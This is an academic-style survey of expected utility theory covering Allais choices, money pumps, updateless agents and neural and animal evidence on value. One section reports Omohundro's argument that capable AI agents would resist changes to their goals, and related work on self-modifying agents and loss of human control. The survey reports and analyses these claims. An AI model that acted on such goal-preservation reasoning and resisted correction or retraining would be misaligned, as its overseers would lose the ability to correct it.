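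By contrast, each dose of heroin makes later euphoria harder to produce, so the price of euphoria rises. If an addict's demand for euphoria falls only a little as its price rises, she will use more and more heroin and get less and less euphoria, even though her utility function never changes.

The explanation makes some testable predictions, for instance that a tax will reduce harmful addictions only slightly and beneficial ones a good deal. But Stigler and Becker also suggest using people's sensitivity to price to tell whether an addiction is harmful or beneficial, and anyone who does this can't then use price sensitivity to test the prediction. They admit that their thesis "does not permit of direct proof" and ask readers to judge it by how useful its explanations are.

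Critics object that an economist can always attribute a change in behaviour to some unobserved stock of skill or habit, which is much like describing outcomes so finely that no choice could contradict the theory. The objection is fair whenever nobody measures the stock. But if a researcher first tests listeners' musical skill and uses it to predict how many concerts they will attend, the explanation can be proved wrong. "De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum" also concedes in a footnote that stable preferences, applied consistently, imply no discounting of the future at all, which is hard to reconcile with the behaviour of the employees in Amsterdam.

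If Stigler and Becker are right about the music lover, she valued music appreciation from the start and could regard lessons as an investment. If her tastes themselves changed, her earlier preferences may have given her no reason to take lessons, or even a reason to avoid them.

### Why a capable agent might protect its goals

Omohundro predicted that advanced AI systems would try to prevent changes to their preferences. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) describes an agent that loves books and an arsonist who would give it the goal of burning them. The agent has a reason to resist, because the change would be a disaster by its present goal. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a chess robot resists having checkers added to its utility function because it would then play less chess. *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) uses the word "drives" for tendencies like resisting such changes, which will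 be present unless designers counteract them.

Omohundro allows exceptions to the rule that agents preserve their utility functions. An agent might add a desire for revenge, even when revenge would harm the agent itself, and let its enemies know so that they leave it alone. A system short of money might adopt the goal of promoting a marketer's products in return for payment. In such cases the agent changes its utility function because doing so serves its present goals, which is the same reason it would usually keep the function unchanged.

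*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out when the argument holds. In its model, an agent chooses at each step both an action in the world and the utility function it will use next. One example is a chess program that discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the program expects to win five of its next ten games, and would stop playing if it made the replacement. Keeping its current function is worth 5 by that function, and replacing it is worth 0. But if the program scores each future step by whichever function it will have at the time, the replacement is worth 10, so it will make the change. The paper concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of changing itself and judges them by its current utility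 function.

The argument needs a premise about how the agent evaluates its future, which doesn't follow from greater intelligence alone. A recent dispute is about the same point. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler argue that an agent that gives up a goal never fails to take the means to a goal it has at the time. For example, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, as her goal requires, and stops on the second, when she no longer has the goal. Critics reply that she went wrong on the first day, when she still wanted a blue wall but didn't press the button, which was necessary for getting one.

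In the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, one participant distinguished an agent that maximises Σₜ V₀(sₜ) from one that maximises Σₜ Vₜ(sₜ), where V₀ is what the agent values now, Vₜ is what it will value at time t, and sₜ is the state of the world at t. The first agent presses the button if doing so has little downside. Southan replied that the paper assumes neither formula and claims only that abandoning a goal is not irrational, which leaves open that AI systems will keep their goals for other reasons. Omohundro's argument therefore still holds as a prediction about agents that already care now about what happens later. Such an agent has a reason to keep its utility function fixed, though the argument doesn't establish that training will produce one.

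The argument also counts against time inconsistency. If Read and van Leeuwen's imaginary planner could rewrite her own motives on Monday, she would make herself want the healthy option on Friday. The pair who share their rewards could likewise lock in their first plan. A system that can modify itself has a reason to remove these reversals. People do the same by cruder means when they sign up for savings plans they can't cancel.

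Direct evidence from AI systems is limited. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) reports 54 experiments in which six language models repeatedly revised themselves. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared among the stated values in most of each model's runs, and stayed there through more than 100 modifications. This is consistent with goal preservation, but the study measured what the models wrote about their values, not how they behaved. GPT-4o kept the same vocabulary through more than 100 revisions, but a blind judge couldn't tell those revisions from the versions before them, so its stability may just mean that little was changing.

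### People who welcome new values

People often allow their values to change, and sometimes set out to change them. The philosopher Agnes Callard describes such cases in *Aspiration* (2018). A student may take a music class because she hopes to learn to love a kind of music she doesn't yet enjoy. She isn't doing it to impress anyone, and she can't yet see clearly what is good about the music. Callard argues that her reason for taking the class is a value that she only partly grasps and is trying to acquire.

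A defender of fixed preferences can answer that the student already has a higher-level preference for better taste, which she protects while her musical preferences change. This may be correct, but it weakens the forecast. If her deepest preference is to value whatever she would value after listening carefully, an observer can't predict what she will pursue, and she won't want to keep her present tastes. An AI with goals like this might accept corrections that Omohundro's chess robot would resist.

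L. A. Paul raised a different difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences, such as having a first child, teach people what something is like and also change what they care about. Someone who has never been a parent can't know how much she would value being one, and her present preferences may be a poor guide to those of the person she would become. If she can't assign the outcome a utility, she can't calculate the expected utility of the choice. A defender can say that she should average over the possibilities, as she would with any other uncertainty. That deals with her ignorance, but she still has to decide whether to judge each possibility by her present preferences or by the ones she would have afterwards.

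Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposed that a person whose values change should decide by a weighted average of the values of her past, present and future selves. Suppose she rates a career in the police at 4 and one in conservation at 6. She knows that if she joined the police she would come to rate that career at 9, while her rating of conservation would stay at 6 if she chose it. By her present values she should choose conservation. If her present self gets a weight of 0.3 and her later self 0.7, the police career scores 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 9 = 7.5 and conservation still scores 6, so she should join the police.

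She is still maximising a single score when she makes this choice. To calculate it, she needs to compare the ratings of different selves on a common scale. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem provides no such scale, even within one life, because it leaves the zero and unit of each self's utility function arbitrary. She also needs to give those ratings fixed weights. If she resets the weights every year to favour her current self, she will abandon her plans for the same reason as the pair who could not wait for their 13.

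## The independence axiom and choices under risk

Someone whose preferences are complete and never change can still fail to maximise expected utility if her choices under risk violate the independence axiom. The axiom requires that if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B, as long as the other 70% is the same in both cases.

The other three axioms are enough to give every lottery a score, with higher scores for lotteries she likes more, but they don't require the score to be an average. She might, for example, take the average payoff and subtract a penalty for how widely the payoffs vary. Independence excludes this, because the penalty for one outcome depends on what the others are. Under independence, each outcome adds its probability times its utility to the score, whatever else the lottery contains. Moving one percentage point of probability from winning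 nothing to winning a million dollars therefore adds the same amount to the score whether it raises the chance of the million from 10% to 11% or from 99% to 100%.

### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that put this to the test. In dollars, the first is between

- A: $1 million for certain
- B: an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing

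and the second is between

- C: an 11% chance of $1 million, and otherwise nothing
- D: a 10% chance of $5 million, and otherwise nothing.

Many people choose A, because they don't want to risk a certain fortune, and D, because 10% seems hardly worse than 11% and the prize is much bigger. No utility function fits both choices. Preferring A to B implies that

u(1M) > 0.89 u(1M) + 0.10 u(5M) + 0.01 u(0).

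Subtracting 0.89 u(1M) from both sides and adding 0.89 u(0) gives

0.11 u(1M) + 0.89 u(0) > 0.10 u(5M) + 0.90 u(0).

The left side is C's expected utility and the right side is D's, so she should choose C. Because this holds whatever the three utilities are, her caution about money can't explain the pattern.

Leonard Savage at first chose A and D himself. He then imagined the lotteries as 100 numbered tickets, one of which would win:

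| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Tickets 12 to 100 make no difference to the choice between A and B, or to the choice between C and D. Without them the two choices are identical. Savage decided that he had made an error and switched from D to C. (One can also reconcile A and D with independence by counting what might have been as part of each outcome, as *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) does, at the usual cost of making the theory harder to refute.)

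### How often people choose this way

Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, collected 81 experiments from 29 studies and concluded that the Allais pattern is fragile. In a preprint reporting two more experiments, Blavatskyy and colleagues list results in which between 26% and 95% of people made two choices that fitted expected utility theory, compared with the 50% that random choice would produce.

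How often people violate the independence axiom depends on how the choices are presented and on the size of the prizes. In 1989 John Conlisk asked 236 people to imagine Allais's choices, and 44% chose A and D, while 7% made the opposite violation, B and C. When he presented the same lotteries in three steps to another group, 11% chose A and D and 17% chose B and C. Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller reported in 2012 that, in a representative sample of the Dutch population, 34% chose A and D when they imagined winning millions, but only 15% did when they imagined prizes of up to about $28, and 19% when prizes of that size were real.

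In some experiments, the pattern reverses. Switching from A to B moves 11 percentage points of probability away from the million, ten to the larger prize and one to nothing. When experimenters split that probability more evenly, B and C become the more common combination. In one such experiment by Aurélien Baillon and colleagues, 44% of 156 people chose the equivalents of B and C, and 6% chose the equivalents of A and D. Choosing B and C violates independence as much as choosing A and D does.

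Allais also described a simpler test for what is now called the common ratio effect. In a 1979 version by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 80% of people preferred 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000. When Kahneman and Tversky divided both chances by four, 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000.

Random error could account for part of this shift. Suppose someone maximises expected utility with some noise and takes the certain 3,000 80% of the time. Dividing both chances by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so under the usual model of noisy choice they would take the 3,000 ticket only 59% of the time. But noise of this kind cannot push the figure below 50%. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, therefore propose counting the effect only when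 the more popular option changes. A survey of 143 experiments had found evidence of the effect in 78% of them. On the stricter test, 41% show it and 7% show the reverse.

In data that Christina McGranaghan and colleagues published in 2024, the effect and its reverse each appear 10% of the time in the same test. Echenique and Tserenjigmid attribute the difference partly to the fact that earlier experimenters tended to choose prizes and probabilities from a narrow range where the effect is strong. People do violate independence, but how often and in which direction depends on the details of the choice.

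### Weighting the probabilities

By the end of the twentieth century, economists had more than ten alternatives to expected utility theory, according to *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory* (2000). The best known is Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, which includes loss aversion and replaces probabilities with decision weights. In the 1992 version, the weight w applies to the chance of winning at least a given amount. Kahneman and Tversky's estimates for gains imply that w(10%) = 0.186, w(11%) = 0.195 and w(99%) = 0.912.

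Suppose a person values $1 million at 1 and $5 million at 1.3. Then the options score:

A: 1

B: 0.186 × 1.3 + (0.912 − 0.186) × 1 = 0.968

C: 0.195 × 1 = 0.195

D: 0.186 × 1.3 = 0.242

So she chooses A and D. If she used the true probabilities instead of the weights, B would score 1.02 and she would choose it over A. The 1% risk of nothing changes her choice because it lowers the weight on winning by 0.088. Reducing the chance of winning from 11% to 10% lowers the weight by only 0.009.

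The philosopher Lara Buchak proposed a similar formula in 2013 for a different purpose. In her risk-weighted theory, a person starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each successive gain in utility, multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p², a lottery's score is the average of the worse result from two independent plays. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the three prizes, A scores 1 and B scores 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901. C scores 0.11² = 0.0121, and D scores 2 × 0.10² = 0.02. This person therefore also chooses A over B and D over C.

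Kahneman and Tversky meant their weights to describe how people respond to probabilities, including their tendency to overrate small chances of large prizes. The person in Buchak's theory understands the probabilities perfectly but cares more about what happens if things go badly, which Buchak considers rational. If Buchak is right, careful thought will not necessarily lead such a person to maximise expected utility.

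Both formulas may be inadequate descriptions of how people choose. In *Risk and Rationality*, Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto (2021) varied which payoffs of two lotteries occurred together, without changing either lottery. They found that people's choices depended on this pairing as well as on probability weighting. A person who compares payoffs side by side doesn't give each lottery its own score, with or without probability weighting.

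Departures from independence can also be small in one sense. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) takes four lotteries of Allais's kind and the choices that prospect theory predicts, and shows that adjusting the probabilities in the axiom by 0.02 is enough to make these choices consistent with it. Expected utility theory may therefore be an adequate approximation for modest, clearly presented gambles, but a poor one where a small risk spoils a near-certainty.

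### Mistakes or preferences

Savage thought his violation of independence was a mistake. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether other people see their own violations the same way. They showed 110 people, mostly students in Ohio, a set of abstract rules illustrated with coloured circles. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to make the choice themselves. The rules included independence, five other axioms, and an absurd opposite of each. Participants then chose between lotteries that earlier researchers had used to provoke violations. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had adopted and their own choices, and could change either, both or neither. Real money depended on their answers at every stage.

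Independence appealed to 83% of participants and its opposite to 14%. But 75% of those who had adopted independence went on to violate it. They responded to the conflicts as follows:

| | Left the conflict | Changed their lottery choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms, 468 violations | 37% | 47% | 13% | 3% |
| Independence, 96 violations | 47% | 34% | 16% | 3% |
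| Independence online, 471 violations | 40% | 31% | 24% | 5% |
| Opposite of independence online, 216 violations | 41% | 31% | 22% | 6% |

Across all the axioms, people who resolved a conflict usually did so in the axiom's favour, which supports Savage. The evidence for independence is weaker. Participants in the laboratory left nearly half of the violations unchanged, perhaps because they were tired or found mixtures of lotteries hard to follow. In the online version, with 500 new participants, those who had adopted the opposite rule changed their choices to fit it just as often. Some revisions may therefore reflect a wish to be consistent with whatever rule one has picked.

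Violations of independence don't seem to be simply failures to think, because more reflective people were less likely to correct them. Online participants with above-average scores on a test of reflective thinking changed their lottery choices in 27% of cases and dropped the axiom in 30%. Those with below-average scores changed their choices in 36% of cases and dropped the axiom in 17%.

A later study, *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), modified the procedure to separate deliberate violations from errors, using four axioms that included a close relative of independence. It found that on a typical axiom, about 60% of participants behaved consistently with expected utility theory, and 25% violated the axiom in a way that had a clear interpretation. Nearly 70% of these violations were intentional.

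These results are relevant to expected utility theory as an ideal as well as a description. Grace's account of how incoherent systems reform themselves requires a system to regard its inconsistency as a fault. Many people like independence as an abstract rule, but when it conflicts with a particular choice, a good number would rather keep the choice than follow the rule.

### Risks already borne

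The usual argument that they ought to change is a money pump. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* traces the idea to Howard Raiffa, who in 1968 split the Allais choices into two stages. Suppose a woman who prefers A to B and D to C holds lottery C, and a trader charges her $100 to swap it for D. He then draws a ticket and tells her only whether its number is 11 or below. If it isn't, she wins nothing and has lost $100. If it is, C has become a certain million and D a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. If she now prefers the certain million, she pays another $100 to swap back. Whatever the ticket's number, she ends up poorer than if she had kept C. If she would prefer the 10-in-11 chance instead, the trader can charge her to swap B for A, then charge her again to swap back if the number is 11 or below.

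She could protect herself by looking ahead. If she foresees that she will swap back to C, she won't pay for D. She will then choose C, like an expected utility maximiser who prefers the certain million, even though she would choose D if there were no second stage.

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, argued instead that she need not want to swap back. The trader assumes that once the draw has eliminated tickets 12 to 100, she will choose as if they had never existed. Machina replied that she has "borne" the risk of those tickets, and that this can still matter to her. So she continues to compare C and D as whole lotteries, and keeps D.

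In Machina's best-known example, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would rather toss a coin for it than simply give it to either of them. After Abigail wins the toss, Benjamin points out that their mother prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and asks for another toss. The mother can reasonably refuse, because he has already had his chance.

Machina's reply, like Thornley's rule for agents with preferential gaps, rejects Decision-Tree Separability by letting the past affect a choice. Gustafsson again objects that the past is a sunk cost. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that much depends on what the woman ultimately cares about. If she values facing one spread of risks rather than another for its own sake, her later choice doesn't defeat her ends.

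Some restrictions on a person's preferences may still apply without full separability. Peter Hammond proved that separability and consistent planning together imply expected utility maximisation, given some mild conditions. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice* (Gul and Lantto, 1990) replaces separability with a weaker requirement. If an option that was best at the start is still available, and everything else on offer was available at the start too, that option should still be acceptable, since nothing has happened to disappoint or elate the chooser. With consistent planning, this requirement is equivalent to betweenness, which says that someone who is indifferent between two lotteries must also be indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two.

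Betweenness permits the choice of A and D, but it excludes the mother's preference for a coin toss. It also excludes Buchak's formula with r(p) = p². That formula scores both a certain million and an even chance of a prize with four times the utility at 1, but scores a coin toss between them at only 0.75. So whether a violation of independence is defensible may depend on its form.

### Possibilities ruled out by observation

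Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, took the argument against separability further in the comments on DragonGod's post. Garrabrant called utility theory a theoretical mistake, which is a stronger criticism than saying that humans don't follow it. As far as Garrabrant knew, every argument for the theory relies on the assumption that when an agent observes something, it stops caring about the possible worlds in which the observation went differently.

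A thought experiment called counterfactual mugging shows why an agent might go on caring. A perfectly reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $50. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $1 million, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads. An agent that considers only what can still happen keeps its $50. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth

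0.5 × (−$50) + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $499,975

on average, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. An agent that could rewrite itself before the toss would make sure that it paid. Garrabrant calls agents "updateless" if they don't dismiss the other possibilities when they learn how the coin landed.

The money pump for independence works only if the woman disregards tickets 12 to 100 once the draw has ruled them out, just as an agent that refuses to pay in the mugging disregards tails. If self-modifying agents would stop disregarding ruled-out outcomes in the mugging, we can't assume that they would disregard them with Raiffa's tickets. An updateless agent could rank lotteries as Allais's subjects do, pick the policy whose overall lottery it likes best, and follow it whatever the draw. Following a policy chosen at the start makes an agent consistent over time whether or not its ranking of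 lotteries satisfies independence, contrary to one commenter's suggestion that such an agent must already satisfy the axiom to be consistent.

Another commenter thought that counterfactual mugging directly violates independence. Let P be paying $50, N not paying, and M the predictor's reward. The agent prefers N to P, but prefers an even mixture of P and M to an even mixture of N and M. This isn't a violation, because the axiom applies only when the same third lottery is mixed into both, and M is $1 million in the first mixture and nothing in the second. The commenter noticed that M's value depends on the choice between P and N. An agent that pays can be maximising expected utility over policies, as in the calculation above. Garrabrant's argument therefore removes a reason for accepting independence without showing that the axiom is false, and Garrabrant claimed only that rational agents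 need not have a utility function. *On Money-Pump Arguments* makes the same case against Gustafsson's use of separability, and recalls Garrabrant describing a utility function as "a pretty innocent concept" if one doesn't assume that it is linear in probabilities.

Vladimir Nesov, who had introduced counterfactual mugging in 2009, replied that coherence is a relation between decisions in several situations. A purely updateless agent makes only one decision, the choice of a policy, so it has no other decision for that one to cohere with. Nesov saw this as a defect of updatelessness as well as a problem for expected utility. He thought any theory of decision should include some kind of coherence, though it is unclear which. In his view, expected utility theory discards possibilities without justification and updatelessness has no concept of coherence, so neither can be used to refute the other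 in its present form.

Garrabrant did not expect systems produced by machine learning to be updateless, at least not by the time humans lose control of them. Systems that understand and can easily modify themselves might quickly become updateless. Omohundro's forecast of expected utility maximisation seemed most likely to hold for these systems, but the same pressure to remove regrettable choices might leave them with no need to satisfy independence.

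Such a system could still be hard to distinguish from a maximiser in everyday choices. Suppose it uses Buchak's formula with r(p) = p², and its utility is proportional to what it wins. If it faces a single choice between 1 unit for certain and an even chance of 3 units or nothing, it scores the gamble at 0.75 and declines. If it expects 1,000 such choices and judges its policy as a whole, it scores always gambling at about 1,473, because the total will almost certainly be close to 1,500 units. Always playing safe scores only 1,000, so the system gambles every time, as a maximiser with the same utilities would. Its violations of independence would appear mainly in large risks that it faces only once.

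## How brains, animals and trained networks produce choices

Systems with different rules can make the same everyday choices, so some researchers have looked for a utility function inside the systems themselves. Neuroscientists have recorded the activity of brain cells in monkeys making choices, and AI researchers have studied what networks learn in training. Biologists have asked whether evolution favours a consistent scale of value, as it might if animals that had one found more food and left more offspring.

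### Neurons that follow value

In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported recordings from monkeys choosing between juices in varying amounts. If a monkey is as likely to take one drop of grape juice as three drops of apple, a drop of grape is worth three drops of apple to it. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad used such exchange rates to put every offer on one scale. They found neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just behind the eyes, whose firing followed that scale regardless of which side each juice was on. Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory distinguishes cells that follow the value of one offer, cells that follow the value of the chosen juice, and cells that indicate which juice the monkey chose. Together they look like parts of a calculation that compares utilities.

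*Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom* (Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo, 2026) tested the continuity axiom directly. For each of two monkeys, the researchers found gambles that it liked exactly as much as a guaranteed amount of juice, and recorded from the amygdala, a region deep in the brain. Some neurons there responded to the probability of a reward and others to its size. When a monkey found a gamble and a certain reward equally good, the average responses of the two groups of neurons matched. But prospect theory also assumes continuity, and its weighted probabilities fitted one monkey's choices clearly better than expected utility theory did. The other monkey's choices were inconclusive. The recordings therefore support the idea that the brain has a scale of value, but they don't show that it averages utilities by their true probabilities.

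Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that the brain normally puts options on a common scale. Experimenters infer value from choices, so anything else that affects choice, such as attention, will correlate with the inferred value. And when an experiment uses only three juices, a neuron that merely tells them apart may happen to fire most for the monkey's favourite and least for its least favourite. As a stricter test, Hayden and Niv propose checking whether neurons thought to represent value respond to two offers of 0.1 ml together as they do to one offer of 0.2 ml, even if the monkey has never seen that pair. As far as they knew, nobody had tried this.

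They also describe how honeybees choose a new home. Potential sites differ in about 20 ways that matter. Each scout checks three or four of these features, judges them badly, and returns to recruit other bees. Better sites still tend to attract more supporters, so a site's support correlates with its overall value even though nothing calculates that value.

More recent recordings give this criticism some support. Perkins and Rich (2025), in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, offered monkeys drinks that differed in sweetness and in the chance of receiving them. Separate bars showed the two attributes, so the monkeys' eye movements revealed which one they were considering. Of the 322 neurons recorded, only about 10% at any moment combined the sweetness and probability of the chosen drink, while 20–30% followed a single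 attribute. The response to the sweetness a monkey was looking at fell as the other drink's sweetness rose, which suggests that these neurons compare sweetness with sweetness before the brain computes an overall value. The monkeys did weigh both attributes, but a model that added sweetness and probability fitted their choices better than the multiplicative model that expected utility theory requires, though the two models make similar predictions.

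Experimenters can also interfere with the orbitofrontal cortex to see how choices change. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (Barack, 2025) reviews evidence on both sides. Electrical stimulation during one of two offers pushes monkeys towards the other offer, as if it had disrupted a value signal. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa, 2022) found that weaker stimulation disrupted the comparison without altering the values of the offers. However, monkeys with damage to the region still learn which objects bring food, though they keep choosing a food after they have eaten their fill of it. The region therefore seems to matter most when the value of something has just changed, and many choices may not depend on it.

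### Learning what to do

Hayden and Niv suggest that the brain often learns what to do without learning what each option is worth. Their main example is an actor-critic system, a standard design in reinforcement learning. The critic predicts how much reward a situation will bring, and the actor stores a tendency to take each action. That tendency grows when the action brings more reward than the critic predicted and shrinks when it brings less.

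Suppose four levers give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. After long training, the actor's tendencies to pull them may be 0, 0, 1 and 0. It always pulls the third lever, and no other lever gives more juice. But its tendencies don't show that the fourth lever is equally good, or that the second is better than the first. A utility function would fit the actor's choices perfectly but wouldn't reliably predict what it would do if somebody removed the third lever.

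A 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues suggests that people learn partly by storing tendencies to choose particular options. Participants learned which of two symbols won money more often, and which of two others lost money less often. They then chose between the worse winning symbol and the better losing one. They tended to choose the losing symbol, which had been the right choice in its pair, although the winning symbol was clearly worth more. Stored tendencies would explain this, as would values measured relative to the alternatives in each pair, but values on one common scale would not.

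Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, replies that actor-critic systems do use a common scale, but only while they learn. To adjust the actor's tendencies, the system has to add up rewards of different kinds, such as food and safety, and compare the totals. This describes the algorithm fairly, but it limits what we can predict from the scale, because a system that no longer uses its values when it acts may choose badly between options it has never had to compare.

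### How the alternatives affect a choice

Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz published some of the earliest recordings of this kind in 1999. The neurons they recorded responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Neurons can fire only so fast, so adjusting their responses to the range of values on offer is efficient.

This adjustment could distort choices. Suppose the cells for each juice fire 20 times a second for the best offer of that juice in a session, and proportionately less for smaller offers. If grape offers are worth up to 10 and apple offers up to 5, an offer worth 5 makes its cells fire 10 times a second if it is grape and 20 if it is apple. A circuit that compared firing rates would choose the apple, although the two offers are worth the same. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*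 (2017) reports that changing the range of offers did not change monkeys' preferences, even though the neurons adjusted. Some later stage must therefore correct for the adjustment.

Another kind of adjustment, called divisive normalisation, reduces the response to each option when the other options are valuable. In a simple version, an option worth V produces a signal of

100 × V / (2 + the total value of all the options).

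Options worth 10 and 8 then produce signals of 50 and 40. Adding a third option worth 5 lowers those signals to 40 and 32, so the better option's lead shrinks from 10 to 8. If the noise in the brain stays the same, the chooser will more often take the second-best option by mistake. In 2013, Kenway Louie and colleagues reported this pattern in monkeys and people, but in 2020 Sebastian Gluth and colleagues could not reproduce it in people.

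Attention can have a larger effect. In one of Sripada's examples, an employer is equally likely to hire a candidate with a good personality and one with a strong work ethic. Then a third candidate applies who closely resembles the one with the good personality. The two similar candidates split the advantage when the employer thinks about personality, while the hard worker gets all of it when he thinks about work ethic. The hard worker's chance of being hired stays at about a half, and the original rival's falls to about a quarter. Although each comparison uses values on a common scale, Sripada accepts that such effects are a decisive problem for standard expected utility theory, which requires preferences between two options to stay the same when a third appears. Evidence that a brain represents value therefore does not show that its owner maximises expected utility.

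### Bees, jays and slime moulds

Animals show similar effects. In 1994 Sharoni Shafir found that some honeybees had circular preferences among artificial flowers that differed in depth and nectar volume. For *Intransitive preferences in hoarding gray jays* (2001), Waite offered wild jays raisins inside tubes, where a bird may feel exposed to predators. The jays preferred one raisin 28 cm inside a tube to two raisins at 42 cm, and two at 42 cm to three at 56 cm. But they didn't prefer the single raisin to the three. In *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees and gray jays* (2002), Shafir, Waite and Smith found that adding a third option changed both species' preferences between the original two.

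Slime moulds also show this effect, although they are single cells without brains. They feed on things like oats and avoid light. In 2011 Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman reported that starved moulds were about equally likely to choose a 3% oat mixture in the dark and a 5% mixture in the light. When they added a 1% mixture in the dark, the moulds chose the 3% mixture more than three times as often as the 5% one. Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?* attributes the change to the 3% mixture looking better beside a poorer one.

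Other animals choose more consistently. *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive* (2013) tested female fish by offering them three males in pairs. Of the 40 females, 36 ranked the males consistently, compared with the 30 expected if they had chosen at random. Results can differ even within a species. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* (2023) finds that worms choose food as if they were maximising utility, whereas *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* (2019) describes three odours that the worms rank in a circle. The experimenters had to adjust the doses carefully to get a reliable circle, so although worms can be inconsistent, this result doesn't show that they usually are.

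### Hunger and future meals

Experimenters can describe options to people, but animals have to learn about them by sampling, which may leave them more or less hungry. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, tested whether hunger explains why adding an option affects animals' choices. Starlings chose between a large amount of food after a long delay and a small amount after a short one. During training, they also met one of two inferior options, one of which provided more food over time than the other. The birds tended to favour the large, slow option more strongly when they had trained with the inferior option that left them hungrier. When the experimenters gave extra food to even out the birds' intake, the difference disappeared. They also produced the difference without any third option, by varying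 how much the birds ate.

The experiment could have missed a small effect of comparison, because each group given a third option had only six birds. Bateson (2002) did find that starlings favoured their first choice over their second more strongly when a third option was present, though their rankings stayed consistent.

Schuck-Paim and colleagues reinterpret earlier findings in the same way. In *Irrational choices in hummingbird foraging behaviour* (2002), adding a poor flower made hummingbirds favour the best flower more strongly over the second best. The energy rates were 92.0 for the best flower, 81.9 for the second best and 59.5 for the poor one. A bird that divided its visits equally between the two better flowers would average about 87. If it then made a fifth of its visits to the poor flower, its average would fall to about 81. The lower intake would leave the bird hungrier, giving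 it more reason to concentrate on the best flower.

In one experiment, some gray jays collected about 62 raisins during training and others about 25. Later, those with 25 were more willing to go deep into a tube for a larger reward. Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest that these birds took the risk because they had less food stored. But Nevai and colleagues (2007) describe jays that became more willing to take risks after experimenters gave them extra food, and offer a model in which this is adaptive too. An explanation that can account for either result is convincing only if researchers use it to predict which result will occur, which Schuck-Paim and colleagues admit is difficult.

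An animal's current options can also affect its choice because they are evidence of what it will find later. Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer showed in 2007 that a fitness-maximising animal can violate transitivity if the options it sees now will also be available later. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion for an animal that maximises its rate of food gain, when a present option may soon disappear or a better one may soon return.

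For example, suppose a bird can eat a nut that provides 10 calories and takes 10 minutes to open, or a berry that provides 4 calories and takes 2 minutes. If it usually gains half a calorie a minute elsewhere, it gives up 5 calories of other food to eat the nut and 1 to eat the berry. The nut is the better choice, with a net gain of 5 calories against 3. The bird then notices a plant that it never eats but that grows where food is plentiful. If it can expect to gain one calorie a minute there, the net gain falls to zero for the nut and 2 calories for the berry, so it should take the berry. An observer who recorded only the options would see the bird switch from the nut to the berry when a plant it never eats was added.

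On these accounts the animal still behaves as if it were maximising a single quantity, such as calories per hour or expected offspring. But the value it assigns to a nut or a berry depends on how hungry it is and what it expects to find next, so predicting its choices requires knowing both.

### The cost of thinking

In the 1950s the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon argued that people have too little information and computing power to maximise utility. He proposed that they take the first option that is good enough, which he called satisficing. Someone selling a house, for example, might set an acceptable price, take the first offer that reaches it, and lower the price if none does. If her acceptable price is £280,000 and she receives offers of £285,000 and £295,000, she will accept whichever comes first, so her choice depends on the order of the offers as well as their size.

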